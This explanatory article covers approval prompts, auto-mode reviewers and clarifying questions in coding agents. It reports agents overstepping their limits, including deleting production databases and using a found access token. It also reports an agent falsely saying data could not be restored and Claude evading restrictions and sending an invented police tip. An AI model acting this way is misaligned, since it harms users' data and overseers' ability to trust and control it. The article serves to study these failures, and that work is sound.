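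In one of two checks that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran, the simulated user brushed off one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did well, while ordinary prompting got worse as such replies became more common. Wrong answers do more harm than these non-answers. If users in the flight example are wrong about their deadline 10% of the time, the average result after asking falls from 0.94 to 0.90. Subtracting the penalty for asking leaves 0.85, which is still better than booking at once, but the advantage has shrunk by almost half. The *Battleship* program allows for such mistakes by assuming that one answer in ten is wrong, which lowers the most information a question can reveal from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

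In the second check, nine people read recorded conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers the simulated user rejected. Six of those answers conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than REVOIR predicts, either because a rough answer is good enough or because they don't notice the mistake. The Nest's designers took a similar risk when they treated a lack of changes as a sign of satisfaction.

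The simulated users in these experiments all had settled preferences from the start. Someone planning a trip may not know whether an early flight is worth the extra money until they see both prices, so if the agent asks before then, their answer will be a guess. In that case, the agent may learn more by showing a first attempt than by asking.

Studies of real people using agents that ask questions are still few and small. In the study in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), 14 programmers did one task with Aporia, an assistant organized around the decisions in a program, and another with Claude Code, which asks questions only occasionally. The randomized experiment in *Need Help?* tested suggestions, which don't make the work wait for the programmer's reply.

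In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% said they wanted a check before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. In UnderSpecBench, by contrast, agents asked questions much more reliably when the target was vague than when the action could cause damage.

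## Approval prompts, interruption and written rules in deployed AI agents

The program around a coding agent's model controls which of the model's commands run, so a user can stop the agent even if the model doesn't request approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users step in before, during and after the work. Anthropic has published figures on how people use these controls, and users seem to pay least attention to approval prompts, the control they see most often.

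### Ways to steer a coding agent

That control is the approval prompt. By default, Claude Code asked the user before every file write and shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user could allow the command, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about commands of that kind.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the project without changing it and proposes a plan, which the user approves or sends back. The agent also has a question tool, which pauses the work and shows a multiple-choice question that the user can instead answer in their own words. While the agent is working, the user can press Escape to interrupt it and type a correction. Afterwards, the user can return the project to an earlier checkpoint.

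Users see a plan before the work starts, when a correction saves the most effort. The plan also describes the job in terms they can compare with what they wanted. An approval prompt shows a single command, and a user who could quickly judge the plan may not be able to tell what a long command will do.

Checkpoints have a narrower reach than UNDO in a text adventure. Claude Code saves a file before its own editing tools change it, but Anthropic's documentation warns that checkpoints do not cover changes made by shell commands. Many of an agent's actions also take effect on other people's computers:

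| What the agent did | How the user can reverse it |
|---|---|
| Edited a file with its editing tool | Restore a checkpoint |
| Changed or deleted a file with a shell command | Use version control or a backup, if either has a copy |
| Deleted data held by another company | Ask the company, if it delays deletions or keeps copies |
| Sent an email or published a document | Send a correction or take it down, though others may have read it |

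Actions in the last row are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and classified only 0.8% as irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people who have to approve too many things stop reading them. By August 2026, users were accepting 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

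A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They did coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

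Anthropic's automatic checker, described below, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had let 800 of those through. They stopped only six that the checker had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so people at work may do better than 13.6%. The change within sessions is more informative, with testers refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest.

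Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people will read a document when they have a real decision to make about it. Attention doesn't explain all of the difference, though, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

In Horvitz's terms, most approval prompts have almost no value of information, because the answer is nearly always yes. Many users have responded by switching them off, which also removes the few prompts that matter. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

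### How auto mode decides what the user has authorised

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans.

Most actions never reach the reviewer. In the version Anthropic first described, the agent could read and search files without review. It could also edit files inside the project without review, because version control makes those edits easy to inspect. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project went to the reviewer unless a narrow rule already allowed them.

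The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, so it does not authorise the agent to start fixing.

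In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it. Inform's parser, which interprets commands in text adventures, would also have taken the best match. Auto mode blocks the deletion because the job might be someone else's.

The reviewer judges authorisation from the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations. Anthropic left those out so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the commands. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for because it lacked their messages.

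If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program asks the user to step in.

The reviewer works in two steps. A quick check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check has flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far:

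| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The reviewer can misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the agent it supervises.

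Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step back for people who read every prompt carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems that customers depend on.

Evidence from ordinary use supports the experiment's result but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

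Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. Not every block interrupts the user, because the agent can often respond by narrowing the action. About 7% of chats that use the reviewer interrupt the user at least once.

### How often people interrupt and agents ask

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, covers the period before auto mode, when users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. It measured the length of Claude Code's turns, where a turn is the work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

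As people gained experience, they approved individual actions less often and interrupted the agent more often. Newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users.

Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise: they stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but The Decoder's summary of the same figures was that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Users who approve each action also have less need to interrupt, because they can stop an action by refusing the prompt. And experienced users may set harder tasks, which would need more correction however closely they were watching.

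Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became harder. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for both kinds of stop, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | | Why people interrupted it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
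| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a quarter of the agent's stops were to clarify a request or get approval. Users supplied context or corrections in nearly a third of their interruptions, some of which the agent could presumably have asked for.

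These figures are not directly comparable with the benchmark results, which look worse because many agents hardly ever asked unless instructed to. The benchmarks recorded whether an agent asked when a detail was missing, while Anthropic counted questions without knowing how many were needed. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may account for some of the stops.

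People were also less involved in more complex tasks. In the data from other companies' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper estimates because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so tasks that give an agent more chances to guess wrong get less step-by-step supervision.

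### What the companies' written rules ask for

AI companies also write down how they want a model to behave when nobody is checking each step. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

Under OpenAI's 2025 revision of the Model Spec, models should follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If a request in conversation leaves something out, the model should normally attempt a useful answer, state its assumptions and ask a question where that would help. If a wrong assumption would do too much harm, the model should ask first or explain that it can't do the task as given. For agents, the document adds a "scope of autonomy" that the agent and the user settle in advance. The scope covers what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to check back.

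In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If someone asks for a word that means "happy", giving only one would be too literal, because they may want several to choose from. Rewriting an essay's argument would be too liberal if the user asked only for help with its flow, since they probably don't want the argument changed. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and should not invent theories about what the user "really" wants.

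Claude's constitution says that waiting for a person wastes time on long tasks, and suggests that Claude make its choices clear and reversible so that it can keep working. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. If Claude can't finish a task within the limits set for it, it should report that rather than get around a safeguard.

The two companies largely agree. Under both documents, the agent should guess when a mistake would do little harm and ask when it would do a lot, which is Horvitz's formula without the numbers. They differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI's rules for agents rely more on limits agreed beforehand, which works well if the user can foresee what the job will involve. Anthropic's rely more on the agent's judgement when a danger arises, which covers surprises but fails if the agent doesn't recognise the danger. Auto mode is stricter than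 the constitution because it treats the agent's own choices as unauthorised even when they are sensible.

### Misread instructions and disregarded limits

An agent may do damage because it misunderstood what the user wanted, or because it understood but went past a limit anyway. A clarifying question can prevent the misunderstanding, but it may not keep the agent within the limit.

Anthropic's incident log includes a clear case of misreading. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent picked out branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it takes initiative in a way the user did not intend. The term covers both an agent that misinterprets an instruction and one that understands the goal but uses a password it happened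 to find. Anthropic counts honest mistakes of fact separately, such as thinking a shared resource exists only for testing.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived. METR collected only cases of this kind, so the list can't show whether they are more or less common than cases in which an agent misread what the user wanted.

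In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it wiped his production database. This happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent disregarded this instruction, which was clear enough that it had no need to ask what he meant. Prisma, a company that makes database software, still cites the case as a warning.

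But the freeze existed only as words in the conversation, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from running the command. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Users evidently should not rely on an agent to tell them whether the action it just took can be undone.

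PocketOS makes software for running car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. According to the AI Incident Database, this happened on 24 April 2026, and the agent had been working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a service for trying out changes.

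In Railway's write-up, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The agent decided that a deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, and carried it out using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it found on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the Railway account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project.

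The main failure was that the agent disregarded a limit. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent used a token it had found, not one it had been given for the task. It may also have been mistaken about what it was deleting, since Abdelwahab observes that agents often fail to distinguish staging from production. In either case, asking the user at the start what they wanted would probably not have helped. The agent needed to stop later, when it reached a step outside its task.

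The deletion took nine seconds, according to a copy of Crane's post headed *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The "confession" was the agent's list of the safety rules it had violated, written when it was asked to explain itself. Because the agent wrote the list after the deletion, it is poor evidence of why the agent acted, but it suggests that the agent had the rules and that they did not prevent the deletion.

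Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the older interface for programs deleted data immediately. Agents use the interfaces made for programs, so the agent had less protection from its own mistakes than a person using the website. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that PocketOS at first believed the data was lost. Railway then recovered it and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions. The delay would protect a customer whether an agent misread an instruction, confused two databases or ignored a rule.

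**Anthropic's own tests, October 2026.** Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites and servers. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, got round limits in its own tool for fetching web pages, and submitted a sensitive form it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect on the world.

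In the first three kinds, Claude got around a restriction when it should have stopped, which goes against what the constitution asks of it. The case involving the form is harder to classify. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude sent an invented tip to a police department. Claude may have taken an instruction to complete a realistic task too literally, or ignored an obvious reason not to send the tip. The wording of the task is not public because Anthropic gives few details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the systems involved.

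These cases also point to a difficulty with auto mode, where a blocked agent is instructed to look for another way to do the job. The user would want a narrower request if the agent had asked for more access than it needed, but if the block means that the user has no right to the data, any other way of getting it is just as wrong. Anthropic tells the agent to find a safer path and not to "route around the block". To know which of these it is doing, the agent has to work out why the limit exists.

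Rijo points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found or how many records it searched, so outsiders cannot work out how often Claude behaves like this. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and it is still searching a much larger set of records for others.
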